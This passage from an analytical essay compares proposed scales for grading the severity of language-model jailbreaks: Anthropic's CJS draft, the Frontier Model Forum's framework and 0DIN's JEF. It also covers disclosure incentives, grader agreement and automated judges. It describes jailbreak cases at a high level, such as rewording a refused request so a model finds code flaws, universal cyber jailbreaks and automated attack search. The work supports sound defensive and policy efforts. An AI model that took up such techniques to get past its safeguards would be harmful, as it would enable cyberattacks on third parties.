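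Groups can also teach prompting. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. A group needs only one skilled member, so a jailbreak too difficult for 99 out of 100 attackers working alone may still be usable by the same 100 people working together.

### From a private report to a public prompt

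An attacker can find a jailbreak, buy one or copy one, and will generally use the cheapest route. FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of finding a jailbreak for four models are therefore only upper limits on the cost of obtaining one. Clymer and colleagues account for purchases by having their hypothetical developer buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever a novice, whom they define as having less than $30,000, could afford them.

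CNAS defines a jailbreak's diffusion as the number of people who can obtain or reproduce it. Diffusion is lowest when a single sophisticated team has the jailbreak, higher when moderately capable groups share methods, and highest when the prompt is public.

Even after a confidential report, graders can't be sure that only the reporter and the developer know the technique, because someone else may have found it independently and have no reason to tell anyone. Officials reportedly suspected that others had found Amazon's method.

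Once somebody publishes a jailbreak technique, others must still write a prompt that works, and how much skill that takes depends on the technique. Anthropic publicly described Amazon's method as asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and anybody who can phrase a request could turn that description into a prompt.

A published technique can also make undiscovered jailbreaks easier to find. In February 2026 AISI published an automated search method that improves an attack using only the model's responses, and CNAS credits it with starting an era of easier jailbreak discovery. The method learns partly from refusals, so it should produce many suspicious requests. A developer that suspends accounts quickly would therefore slow it down much more than one that doesn't.

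Nobody needs prompting skill to use a jailbreak once its prompt is public. Publication also helps the developer by giving it an exact example to block. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer adds jailbreaks reported on the internet to its training data and updates its models every 24 hours. By comparison, Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing Amazon's report and building a classifier against the technique.

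A jailbreak that many people use briefly can do less harm than one that a few people use for a long time. If 1,000 people a day use a public prompt and the developer blocks it after two days, that makes 2,000 person-days of use, much of it by curious people who mean no harm. If a criminal group of 20 secretly uses a jailbreak for 200 days, that makes 4,000 person-days, all by people who intend harm.

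### The flaw or the present moment

Discoverability covers both how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak from scratch and who already knows it. The effort depends on the model and its safeguards, though it falls as search methods improve. A single post can change who knows the jailbreak overnight, even if the model stays the same.

Anthropic's CJS draft combines ease of discovery and public availability in one discoverability score. A technique gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be, and zero if it takes months of specialist work "and/or" a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. These criteria conflict for Amazon's finding. Rewording a refused request is among the first things anyone would try, which points to a high score, but a trusted partner reported it privately, which gives zero on the "or" reading. In Tom's Hardware's account of the Forum's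 scale, the lowest score depends on the cost of the search or the special access it requires, not on confidentiality, although the highest score still goes to techniques that anyone can look up.

In software security, CVSS records known exploitation separately from its base score. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System forecasts exploitation using more than 1,400 features and data from organisations that watch for attacks, according to Resilient Cyber. Outsiders would find it hard to build an equivalent for jailbreaks of hosted models, because the attempts go through the developer's own systems.

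Giving confidential jailbreaks a low score is reasonable as a forecast, since fewer people know about them and can use them, but it also encourages secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers grade reports themselves and have an interest in low grades. Anthropic's bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed, unless it agrees. If confidentiality lowers the score, a developer can therefore lower a grade with a non-disclosure agreement, without changing the model.

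The confidentiality rule would give researchers a reason to publish jailbreaks, because the score responds to publicity but not to private reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the developer of the Grok models about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Under the rule, keeping the prompt private would have lowered the jailbreak's score, while posting it would have raised the score to the maximum. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that some researchers already publish to force a quick fix.

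Their remedy is to keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but let researchers describe techniques at a high level after the developer has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed. This seems sensible for most jailbreaks, but less so for methods as simple as Amazon's, where a high-level description reveals nearly the whole method.

### Months to find, a minute to copy

Suppose a team of experts spends six months finding a jailbreak that is a single paragraph of text, and reports it in confidence. Under the CJS draft, it gets zero for discoverability, and if the paragraph works on the first try for anyone, it gets the top mark for ease of weaponization. If the paragraph then leaks, its discoverability score rises from zero to the top of the scale within hours.

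The six months of work needed to find a jailbreak also offer less protection than it seems. If twelve equally skilled teams search independently and each needs six months on average, one of them will find such a jailbreak about every two weeks. Some of those teams may not report what they find.

The score of zero is accurate only if the fix comes quickly. If the chance that the paragraph leaks, or that someone hostile finds it independently, is 0.5% a day, the risk adds up to about 14% over 30 days and about 84% over a year. The 0.5% figure is invented, but any steady daily risk accumulates in the same way. A low score gives the developer a reason to delay the fix, and the score becomes less accurate as the delay grows.

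A better approach is to grade such a jailbreak twice, once as things stand and once as if it will become public tomorrow. The developer should use the first grade to judge whether people are in danger now, and the second to decide how long the fix may take. In setting that deadline, the effort needed to find the jailbreak should count only towards the chance that someone else finds it before the fix. Clymer and colleagues include a similar precaution in their safety case, which requires the developer to estimate the risk over the following month or more if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. They use a month as a stand-in for the time a developer needs to notice and correct a problem.

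Fixing a jailbreak quickly limits some harms more than others. Blocking a public prompt after two days ends most of the damage if the prompt helps people write fraudulent messages. But if it yields instructions for making a dangerous virus, anyone who saved the instructions in those two days still has them.

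## Combining the criteria into one grade

The same jailbreak often looks serious on one criterion and minor on another. A one-paragraph prompt that took experts six months to find is very hard to discover but very easy to use, and a developer still has to decide how soon to fix it. A scale that gives a single grade therefore needs a rule for how far a high mark on one criterion makes up for a low mark on another. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum both add the marks together and give marginal uplift a special role in the result.

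### Anthropic's draft scale

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, numbered 0 to 4. CJS-0 is called Informational, and the levels above it are Low, Medium, High and Critical. Anthropic intends the levels to be exponential, so each is several times as serious as the one below. Grading takes four steps:

1. The grader scores capability gain, Anthropic's name for marginal uplift. If the score is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is Informational.
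2. Otherwise, the grader scores breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability.
3. The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level.
4. The grader may raise that level but may not lower it.

Capability gain is worth up to 4 points. SecurityBrief UK describes three grades of discoverability, depending on whether a technique is already public, takes standard testing effort to find, or requires specialist work and confidential reporting. These fit scores of 2, 1 and 0 respectively. If breadth and ease of weaponization are also scored from 0 to 2, the total can reach 10. The highest totals fall into the Critical level.

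Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise a level. Two, already discussed, are a single output serious enough to need its own response and a jailbreak that links with other open findings. The other is a jailbreak that will take a long time to patch because it exploits a fundamental capability. None of the four axes measures how long a jailbreak will stay usable, so graders can account for this only through their own discretion.

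The rule against lowering a level stops a developer from arguing a High down to a Medium by pointing to circumstances the scoring missed. But a developer can get an even lower grade by scoring capability gain as zero, which skips the other three axes. A jailbreak with full marks on those axes totals 7 if its capability gain is 1, but is graded CJS-0 if its capability gain is zero. A disagreement over whether capability gain is 0 or 1 therefore affects the grade far more than a one-point disagreement on any other axis.

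It is also unclear whether a grader can raise the grade of a jailbreak that scored zero. Anthropic tells graders to stop at zero, but also lets them raise a finding that becomes materially worse in combination with others. A technique that adds nothing alone could supply the missing step in a longer attack. A grader who stops at zero would call it Informational, while one who checks for combinations first might call it High. Checking for combinations before stopping would be safer.

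### Log4Shell at three points

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging component that a huge number of programs used. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a specially written piece of text. The flaw became public in December 2021.

Anthropic gives three related hypothetical examples in which someone jailbreaks a model into finding this flaw. Two are set in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find it. The third is set today, when every scanner detects it. The model does the same thing in all three, but the capability gain in the third is zero, so the jailbreak drops to CJS-0.

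The two December examples share a baseline, so any difference between their grades has to come from something else. The following scores are illustrative and use the ranges above:

| Situation | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021, a technique that needs expert prompting and that a trusted reporter keeps private | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
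| December 2021, a public prompt that works at once | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Today, the same public prompt | 0 | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | CJS-0 |

Breadth is zero because Anthropic gives no points to a technique that works on only one vulnerability. Without the rule that stops grading at zero, today's public prompt would score 4 for being easy to find and use. That would tie it with the private technique that, in December 2021, could have exposed many of the world's servers before anyone had a fix.

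The example also shows that the rule against lowering a grade applies only within one assessment. A new assessment uses a new baseline and can give a much lower grade.

The timing of the drop is less clear than the example suggests. Once the flaw was public, a jailbreak that only helped find it added nothing, even though thousands of servers were still unpatched and attackers were exploiting them. A low grade would be correct at that point, because the remedy was to update the logging component, and fixing the model would have protected nobody. But a jailbroken model might also help an attacker write a working exploit from the public report. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes do this and says that is why it blocks automatic exploit writing. So capability gain could be zero for finding the flaw and still be high for exploiting it, and a grader has to say which task the score refers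 to.

### The Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum invited comments on version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on it in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware.

Graders rate a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four criteria. Capability gain and capability scope make up the severity category, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up the likelihood category. Tom's Hardware describes the two ends of each rating:

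| Criterion | Rating of 0 | Rating of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Adds nothing to what existing models or tools offer | The model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target, and nobody can adapt it | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs steering by highly knowledgeable people | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
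| Ease of discovery | Takes very heavy spending, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The grader adds the scores of the two categories to get a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain then sets both a minimum and a maximum for that rating. These limits presumably differ, because otherwise the final rating would always equal the capability gain and the other three ratings would have no effect. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets the lowest rating whatever its other ratings are.

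Tom's Hardware's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Criminals already sell this service, so the jailbreak adds nothing unless the resulting attack is better than one an attacker could buy. Anthropic prohibits this use, and its classifiers are meant to block all requests for it. A jailbreak can therefore defeat a safeguard against something the developer always forbids and still be rated zero, the lowest rating. The Forum says that a jailbreak rated zero can still be harmful, but that ordinary measures such as platform policies and standard cybersecurity ratings should deal with it.

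The capability-gain rating defines a 0 by what attackers could do with other tools, but a 3 by what the same model could do without safeguards. These definitions don't conflict for a leading model, because the unguarded model is far ahead of the alternatives. Three years later, though, free models may have caught up, and a jailbreak that completely removes the old model's safeguards would then fit both definitions. It should presumably be rated 0, since the Forum expects its baseline to move as models improve.

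Comparing a jailbroken model with an unguarded version is much easier than estimating what attackers could do with everything else on the market, because the developer has both versions and can run them on the same tasks. CJS instead gives its top mark for expert-level output, so a jailbreak that recovers only half of an extremely capable model's skill could still get full marks.

The press accounts of the framework also differ on what scope means. In Kumari's summary, capability scope covers how broad "or powerful" the unlocked capability is, so a grader would count power twice, under both capability gain and scope. Tom's Hardware describes scope as the number of kinds of attack, which avoids the double counting.

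### Scales that weigh other things

The CNAS paper describes a jailbreak along four axes: universality, depth (how long an interaction the technique keeps working through), unlocks (the harmful capability that becomes available) and diffusion. Depth is the main addition, since neither CJS nor the Forum's framework rates it separately. The Forum's top mark for ease of deployment does require an automated attack, which usually needs some depth. Under CJS, a grader would have to reflect depth in the score for capability gain or ease of weaponization.

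0DIN, which runs a jailbreak bounty programme, uses a formula that measures something quite different. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* presents its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF) as a way of ranking jailbreak tactics, in the role that CVSS plays for software flaws. The formula is

JEF = 10 × (0.25 BV + 0.15 BM + 0.30 RT + 0.30 FD)

where BV is the share of five vendors whose models the tactic affects, BM is the share of ten models, RT is the share of subjects to which someone can retarget the tactic, and FD is fidelity, meaning how fully the models produce the prohibited content. In 0DIN's example, a tactic works on three vendors, seven models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity. It scores 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 6.95.

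Three of the four terms, worth 70% of the score, measure breadth, and none measures uplift. In *JEF Framework Expansion*, Thal (2026) announced seven scoring attributes covering subjects from chemical and biological threats to copyright violations. Each produces a fidelity score from 0 to 100 based on how much prohibited content a model outputs. A tactic that gets only song lyrics, but gets them from all ten models with full fidelity, scores 7.0. A tactic that gets one model to reveal a single catastrophic software flaw could score at most 3.65, even if 0DIN had an attribute for that, because it affects one vendor and one model and has an RT of zero.

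The formula makes more sense for a bounty programme that wants reports useful to several companies. It would be misleading as a measure of danger, and a government that treated a JEF score of 7 like a CVSS score of 7 could easily react to the wrong jailbreak.

### Four jailbreaks on both scales

To compare CJS with the Forum's framework, suppose that graders receive reports of four jailbreaks:

- A public prompt gets a chatbot to swear. Anyone can paste it, and it works every time.
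- Amazon's researchers get Fable 5 to find flaws by rewording a request that it refused.
- A single-flaw jailbreak gets a model to find one new critical vulnerability in widely used software and works on nothing else. It needs an expert and many attempts, and the finder reports it in confidence.
- A private universal jailbreak unlocks every kind of cyberattack at expert level. It too needs expert prompting, took months to find and reached the developer in confidence.

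Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores below are rough judgements based on the published descriptions. Each list scores capability gain, breadth or scope, ease of use, and discoverability, in that order.

| Jailbreak | CJS scores | CJS total | Forum ratings | Forum total before the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing | 0 | CJS-0 | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 3 |
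| Amazon's finding, if it adds nothing | 0 | CJS-0 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 4 |
| Amazon's finding, if it adds a little | 1, 1, 1, 0 to 2 | 3 to 5 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 5 |
| Single-flaw jailbreak | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3 |
| Private universal jailbreak | 4, 2, 0, 0 | 6 | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 6 |

Both scales cover only cyberattacks, so a prompt that gets a model to swear falls outside them, but scoring it anyway shows why capability gain needs a special role. On the Forum's framework, the swearing prompt has the same raw total as the single-flaw jailbreak, and only the cap on jailbreaks with no capability gain separates them. CJS would produce a similar tie if grading didn't stop when capability gain is zero, because a grader could give the swearing prompt two points each for ease of use and discoverability.

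Amazon's finding is the hardest to grade. If Anthropic's tests on weaker models are right, capability gain is zero and both scales put the finding at the bottom. But if Fable 5 found the flaws more reliably than those models, a grader might reasonably give one point for capability gain. The finding's CJS total is then 3 if the grader gives zero for discoverability because the report was confidential, or 5 if the grader gives full marks because the trick is easy to think of.

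With a total of 5, Amazon's finding would rank above the jailbreak that exposes a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, which is plainly the wrong order. Anthropic's discretionary rule exists for such cases, and the example given in the rule is almost exactly that single-vulnerability jailbreak. The correct grade for Amazon's finding still depends on whether its uplift is zero or one, which outsiders can't determine without knowing how often each model succeeded.

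Administration officials raised the concern in June that the same trick might work on harder targets, and none of these grades reflects that possibility. The CJS scores describe what a technique has unlocked so far. If someone showed that rewording got Fable 5 to find flaws that only top experts could find, the finding's capability gain score could rise from 1 to 4, and its total to between 6 and 8. A grader could note this possibility beside the grade, but neither scale has an axis for how thoroughly anyone has tested a technique.

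CJS grades severity on five levels. Minor, narrow harmful and universal are the three classes of a separate system, which sorts techniques by what they get past. Anthropic's earlier description of the finding as "minor" is therefore not a CJS level, and Resilient Cyber merges the two systems when it refers to a "five-tier taxonomy" running from minor to universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak of an outdated model could be CJS-0.

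### What addition gets wrong

Suppose graders receive a fifth report, about a public prompt that anyone can paste and that gives slight help with every kind of hacking. Its CJS scores of 1, 2, 2 and 2 add up to 7, so it outranks the single-flaw jailbreak (4) and the private universal jailbreak (6). On the Forum's ratings, its raw total is 10 out of 12, compared with 3 and 6 for the other two. Simple addition distorts the Forum's ranking more than the CJS ranking because the Forum's criteria all have the same range, so capability gain supplies only a quarter of the maximum total.

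Under CJS, a jailbreak with the lowest non-zero capability gain can score anywhere from 1 to 7, and one with the highest can score from 4 to 10, so any total from 4 to 7 is consistent with both. If the assumed ranges are right, 22 combinations of scores add up to 6. They include the private universal jailbreak and a public prompt that offers slight help and scores near the maximum for ease of use. A government that sees only the total can't tell whether the threat is one dangerous group or thousands of amateurs.

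The discretionary rule can partly fix this by letting a grader raise the single-flaw and private universal jailbreaks to Critical. But the grader can't lower the public prompt's grade, so corrections only raise grades, and over time more findings will end up near the top. If many findings are Critical, the level will no longer help developers decide what to fix first.

Converting totals to levels distorts the grades further. Totals of 6 and 7 may fall in the same level, which erases the difference between them, or in different levels, so that one point on discoverability makes the jailbreak count as several times more serious.

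Whether the public prompt should rank below the private universal jailbreak depends on facts that a total score leaves out. Suppose 10,000 people use the public prompt, and it raises each person's chance of a successful attack by one percentage point. That is 100 extra attacks, which cost $2 million at $20,000 each. Suppose also that a hostile group has a 5% chance of independently finding the private jailbreak before the developer fixes it, and would use it to carry out three extra major attacks. If a major attack costs $50 million, the expected loss is 0.05 × 3 × $50 million = $7.5 million, and the private jailbreak is worse. If a major attack costs $5 million, the expected loss is $750,000, and the public prompt is worse. The two are equal when a major attack costs about $13 million.

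These numbers are invented, but they show how much the harm from one successful attack matters, and CJS hardly records it. CJS mentions severe consequences only in its description of the top mark for capability gain. Two jailbreaks that both reach expert level could get the same four points even if one threatens a retailer's website and the other a power grid. A scale that also covered weapons would need a separate hazard score much more, because the harm from a successful attack would vary far more widely.

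### Multiplying instead

Multiplying the scores directly gives badly wrong grades, even though expected harm is the product of the number of attackers, each one's chance of success and the harm when one succeeds. The private universal jailbreak scores 4 × 2 × 0 × 0 = 0, and so does the single-flaw jailbreak, while the public prompt scores 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Every jailbreak that is hard to discover gets the same grade as one that only unlocks swearing.

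The zeros cause the problem because they mean different things on different axes. A capability gain of zero means that the jailbreak adds nothing, so the product should be zero, but a discoverability of zero means only that few people are likely to get the technique. Adding one to every score except capability gain before multiplying removes the misleading zeros. The public prompt then scores 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, the private universal jailbreak scores 4 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 12, and the single-flaw jailbreak scores 4. The order is the same as under addition, but the public prompt's lead is larger. Multiplying won't correct the ranking if the scores understate how much more harm an expert-level attack does.

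If each point means multiplying the risk by a fixed factor, adding scores is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, as with logarithms. Anthropic calls its scale "logarithmic in spirit", which suggests this reading. It also explains why CJS needs a separate rule for zero capability gain. No score on a logarithmic scale is low enough to represent zero risk, so those cases have to be removed before adding.

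On this reading, however, each point represents too small an increase in risk. Suppose the four levels above Informational share the ten points evenly, and "several times" means five times. Each point then multiplies the risk by about 1.9. Going from zero to full marks on both ease of weaponization and discoverability multiplies it by about 13, but a prompt that anyone can copy and paste may have thousands of times as many users as a technique known to one team. Going from the lowest non-zero capability gain to the highest multiplies the risk by about 7, but the real difference between slight help and an expert-level attack may also be a factor of thousands. Adding the points understates both differences, and it ranks jailbreaks correctly only if it understates them about equally.

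A simple correction is to count capability gain more heavily. The public prompt beats the single-flaw jailbreak because it has six more points on the other axes and only three fewer on capability gain, so the single-flaw jailbreak comes out ahead only if a point of capability gain is worth more than two points elsewhere. The private universal jailbreak beats the public prompt once a point of capability gain is worth more than one and a third points elsewhere. If each point of capability gain counted three times, the private universal jailbreak would score 14, the single-flaw jailbreak 12 and the public prompt 9.

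### Letting capability gain set the limits

The Forum's floor and ceiling address the same problem by restricting how far the other criteria can move the grade, rather than by changing the value of a point. A simple version could use the CJS scores. The grade would start at the capability gain score, rise by one level if the other three scores add up to 5 or 6, and fall by one level if they add up to 0 or 1. It would always be 0 for a jailbreak with no capability gain and stay between 1 and 4 for any other.

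| Jailbreak | Scores | Addition, with a stop at zero | Multiplication | Capability gain with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public prompt with slight uplift | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Private universal jailbreak | 4, 2, 0, 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Single-flaw jailbreak | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Amazon's finding, if it adds a little | 1, 1, 1, 0 to 2 | 3 to 5 | 0 to 2 | 1 |
| Swearing | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

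The three results columns show a total, a product, and a level, so only the order within each column matters. Addition and multiplication both rank the public prompt first. The version with limits ranks the private universal jailbreak first, then the single-flaw jailbreak, then the public prompt.

The ceiling keeps the public prompt from getting a top grade just because it is easy to use. A ceiling alone would not raise the grade of a dangerous jailbreak that scores low because it is narrow and hard to use, such as the single-flaw jailbreak, so a floor is also needed. CJS has a ceiling only at zero and relies on the grader's discretion instead of a floor.

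Limits based on capability gain also have a drawback. In this version, a jailbreak that adds slight uplift can never rise above level 2, even if a million people use it. That grade would be too low for a technique that makes each of a million attacks slightly more likely to succeed, because the harm comes from the number of attacks. Graders could keep the discretion to raise a grade when the number of likely users is enormous.

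The limits also put most of the weight on capability gain, the criterion that is hardest to measure. Anthropic's check on Amazon's finding left out the number of attempts, and the largest laboratory trial of AI assistance couldn't distinguish between no uplift and a more than twofold rise in success. With the limits, an error of one point in capability gain moves the grade by about one level, which is supposed to mean several times the risk. Under addition, the same error usually changes the total by one point out of ten. However, addition with a stop is much more sensitive to error between zero and one. Scoring the public prompt's capability gain as 1 instead of 0 moves it from CJS-0 to a total of 7, compared with a move from 0 to 2 under the version with limits.

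### Choosing a formula

The five jailbreaks in the table form ten pairs to put in order. Stopping at zero settles the four pairs that include swearing. Two more need no weighting, because the private universal jailbreak scores at least as high as the single-flaw jailbreak on every axis, and the public prompt scores at least as high as Amazon's finding. In each of the remaining four pairs, one jailbreak offers slight help and is easy to use, while the other offers expert-level help and is hard to use. Their order depends on how the chosen formula weighs ease of use against the level of help.

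For cyber jailbreaks, there is a good case for a formula that lets capability gain dominate. Slight help with hacking mostly reaches people who can get similar help elsewhere. Expert-level help could enable attacks that would not otherwise happen, and a jailbreak that is hard to devise may become easy to use overnight if somebody publishes a working prompt. The case is weaker for harms that depend on volume, such as fraud, where a formula closer to plain addition would work better. Using one formula for both would probably misgrade one of them.

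In principle, the best method would be to multiply estimates of three quantities: how many hostile people will obtain the technique before the fix, how much it raises each one's chance of success, and how much harm a success does. The product is an estimate of harm, and two graders who disagree can see which estimate is responsible. But each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and a developer with a new report has little information about any of them, which is partly why scores from 0 to 4 are crude.

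Another option is a lookup table based on experts' rankings, like the one behind CVSS 4.0. A table for jailbreaks would be much easier to build than that one. If the ranges above are right, CJS has 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations with some capability gain, plus one for all jailbreaks with none, and the Forum's framework has 3 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 192, plus one. Experts could rank these directly, and many of the comparisons would be trivial because one combination is at least as high as the other on every axis.

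Resilient Cyber reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, is developing a broader severity scale for AI vulnerabilities. The project has combined its numerical score with the SSVC decision tree. A decision tree has the same advantage as a lookup table, which is that its designers must decide explicitly how to handle a dangerous jailbreak that is hard to use. They could send the single-flaw jailbreak to an urgent branch, where the first action is to warn the maker of the vulnerable software. Once the maker fixes the flaw and users install the update, a jailbreak that could find only that flaw no longer helps attackers, even if the model is unchanged.

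## Who assigns the grade, and what it should trigger

Whatever formula a scale uses, the people best placed to assign the scores usually gain or lose from the result. Even a slight bias can matter, because a single point of capability gain can decide whether a jailbreak counts as Informational under CJS.

### Who gains from which grade

Developers generally grade reports about their own models, often by criteria they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the criteria differ so much that one company's top-severity finding might barely interest another. They also argue that developers have reason to grade low, because companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of a model's risks could help a plaintiff prove the developer was negligent. By the same reasoning, if a developer grades a jailbreak Critical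 and takes three weeks to fix it, the grade could be used as evidence that it acted too slowly.

Some developers hardly grade jailbreaks at all. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in August 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic gave outsiders a concrete way to report jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Meta excluded them from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google pointed people to buttons in its products that let them mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the technique that produced it.

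People who report jailbreaks have the opposite incentive, since a high grade can bring them money and reputation, and a reporter who works for a competitor may also want to embarrass the developer. Gleave has a stake too, because his organisation tests models for developers and more outside scrutiny would mean more demand for its work. Government officials who have just ordered a model off the market will want a grade that justifies the order, while officials who want their country's companies to stay ahead may prefer a low one.

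The organizations that wrote these scales have a stake in the grades. Anthropic drafted CJS, and the Forum's members build the models that its framework covers. Resilient Cyber argues that such a scale will face the same doubts as one that software vendors wrote for their own flaws. It favors handing the work to OWASP or a similar body, and considers OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) the best fit. The essay's author discloses that he is a founding member of AIVSS. Other founding members come from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the scale there would reduce the developers' influence without removing it.

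### What developers know

There are still good reasons for developers to grade first. The Forum's top rating for capability gain is measured against the unguarded model, which outsiders normally can't run. The developer can also search its logs to find out whether anyone else has used the technique. It can start immediately, and Anthropic said in June 2026 that it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

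Secrecy is another argument for grading jailbreaks in-house. If each person who sees a working prompt has a 1% chance of leaking it, the risk of a leak is about 5% with five readers and about 40% with fifty. An outside review that passes the prompt around several agencies could therefore make the jailbreak more dangerous.

Most of these advantages come from information, which a developer can share. Anthropic has offered US government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with technical staff to help with testing. It has also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and give them the new safeguards to test. If developers keep such promises, speed is the main reason left for letting them grade alone.

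### Graders outside the company

CNAS proposed an independent process on 26 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still off the market. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency (NSA) would receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and variants of it, and test it on models from across the industry. They would then assess its severity, share the result within the government and decide when the public could learn of it.

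Two of these steps would have helped with Amazon's finding. Trying variants would have tested the administration's worry that the same trick might work on harder targets. Running the attack on other companies' models would have repeated Anthropic's comparison without relying on a company with a stake in the result. A body that sees reports about every company can also get a shared jailbreak fixed on all the affected models at once, so no company can excuse its own flaw by pointing to the others.

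The choice of agencies is harder to defend. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the export-control order, so its staff would sometimes have to grade a finding their own department had already acted on. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence, partly by breaking into computers, and might prefer to keep some jailbreaks secret. CNAS would nevertheless give the two agencies authority over disclosure.

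Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse independent of any one company. It would grade reports by a standard rubric, ask outside specialists to check the most serious outputs, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. Developers would fund its rewards to reporters, which would leave them some leverage over it. CERT/CC has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws in roughly this way since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. The tool is at an early stage and works only if developers respond.

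A developer could assign the grade first and let outsiders check it afterwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting reporters appeal to an independent expert. The developer's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the developer would include the number of such decisions in its published statistics.

Appeals depend on a reporter willing to complain, so random checks would also be useful. Suppose a developer grades 200 reports in a year and understates 20 of them. An auditor who regrades 30 chosen at random has about a 97% chance of picking at least one of the 20. The auditor should look hardest at low grades, because a report wrongly graded Informational may never be reviewed again, while one wrongly graded Critical will attract attention anyway. A different grade from the auditor is evidence of bias only if honest graders would usually agree on the grade.

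### How well people agree

Even experienced CVSS users often score the same flaw differently. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who had been assessing flaws with CVSS for 6.5 years on average. Each scored four flaws from written descriptions, using version 3.1. For a flaw in the Chrome browser, about 70% said the attack came over the network and 30% said it was local. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat, about 60% chose local and 40% chose network. Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings.

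That last figure is the share of people who changed, which is larger than the share of ratings that changed. If changing any one of the four ratings counted, and each rating had the same independent chance of changing, a 25% chance per rating would produce it. The researchers also deliberately chose types of flaw and parts of the scale that experts already argued about, so the results probably exaggerate everyday disagreement. The participants worked alone, whereas a real evaluation usually involves about ten people.

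The study is still discouraging for anyone designing a jailbreak scale, because the inconsistencies had more to do with unclear metrics than with the evaluators' experience or knowledge of the documents. Training graders might therefore not help much. Attack vector is also a fairly simple matter of where an attack comes from, while capability gain requires estimating what every other model and tool on the market could do.

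Graders did much better with AIVSS. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, one rater scored a set of threats, and eight other people from universities and industry then applied the same rubric. Their answers led to the same severity band as the first rater's in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%). It probably helped that they had practised on two examples and that they answered questions about each threat instead of choosing a band themselves.

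If nine threats in ten belonged to one band, two people who picked bands at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time, so agreement of 92.5% can mean less than it seems to. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that a scale measures the right thing. Eleven of the questions were the CVSS 4.0 base metrics, which can give a swearing jailbreak and a weapons jailbreak identical values, so graders could agree perfectly and still miss how dangerous a jailbreak is.

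No published study appears to have measured how often graders agree when using CJS or the Forum's framework. If two graders matched on each of the four CJS axes 80% of the time, independently, they would match on all four only 41% of the time. Their final grades would match more often, because some differences would cancel out in the total and others would disappear when the total was converted to a level. In a useful and inexpensive test, twenty people could grade the same ten reports, first from the written description and then with full results from weaker models. This would show how much of the disagreement better evidence removes.

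An auditor can detect bias even among inconsistent graders, because honest errors should go in both directions. Suppose the auditor regrades 30 reports from the middle of the scale and disagrees with the developer on 12. If the auditor's grade were equally likely to be higher or lower than the developer's, it would be higher in at least 11 of the 12 only about 0.3% of the time. This test doesn't work for reports graded Informational, since their grades can only go up. For those, the auditor needs a second outside grader to measure how often two people with no stake in the grade disagree.

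### Automated judges

Researchers who test thousands of answers usually have software decide which attacks succeeded. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six such judges with human labels on two sets of answers. Three people labelled each of the 400 answers in the first set, and their agreement was high (0.823, where 1 is perfect). The second set had 330 answers and left out outright refusals, which are easy to judge.

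| Judge | Accuracy, first set | Accuracy, second set |
|---|---|---|
| JADES, which splits a request into parts and scores each | 92.3% | 95.2% |
| StrongREJECT, which checks for refusal and then rates the answer | 89.5% | 93.0% |

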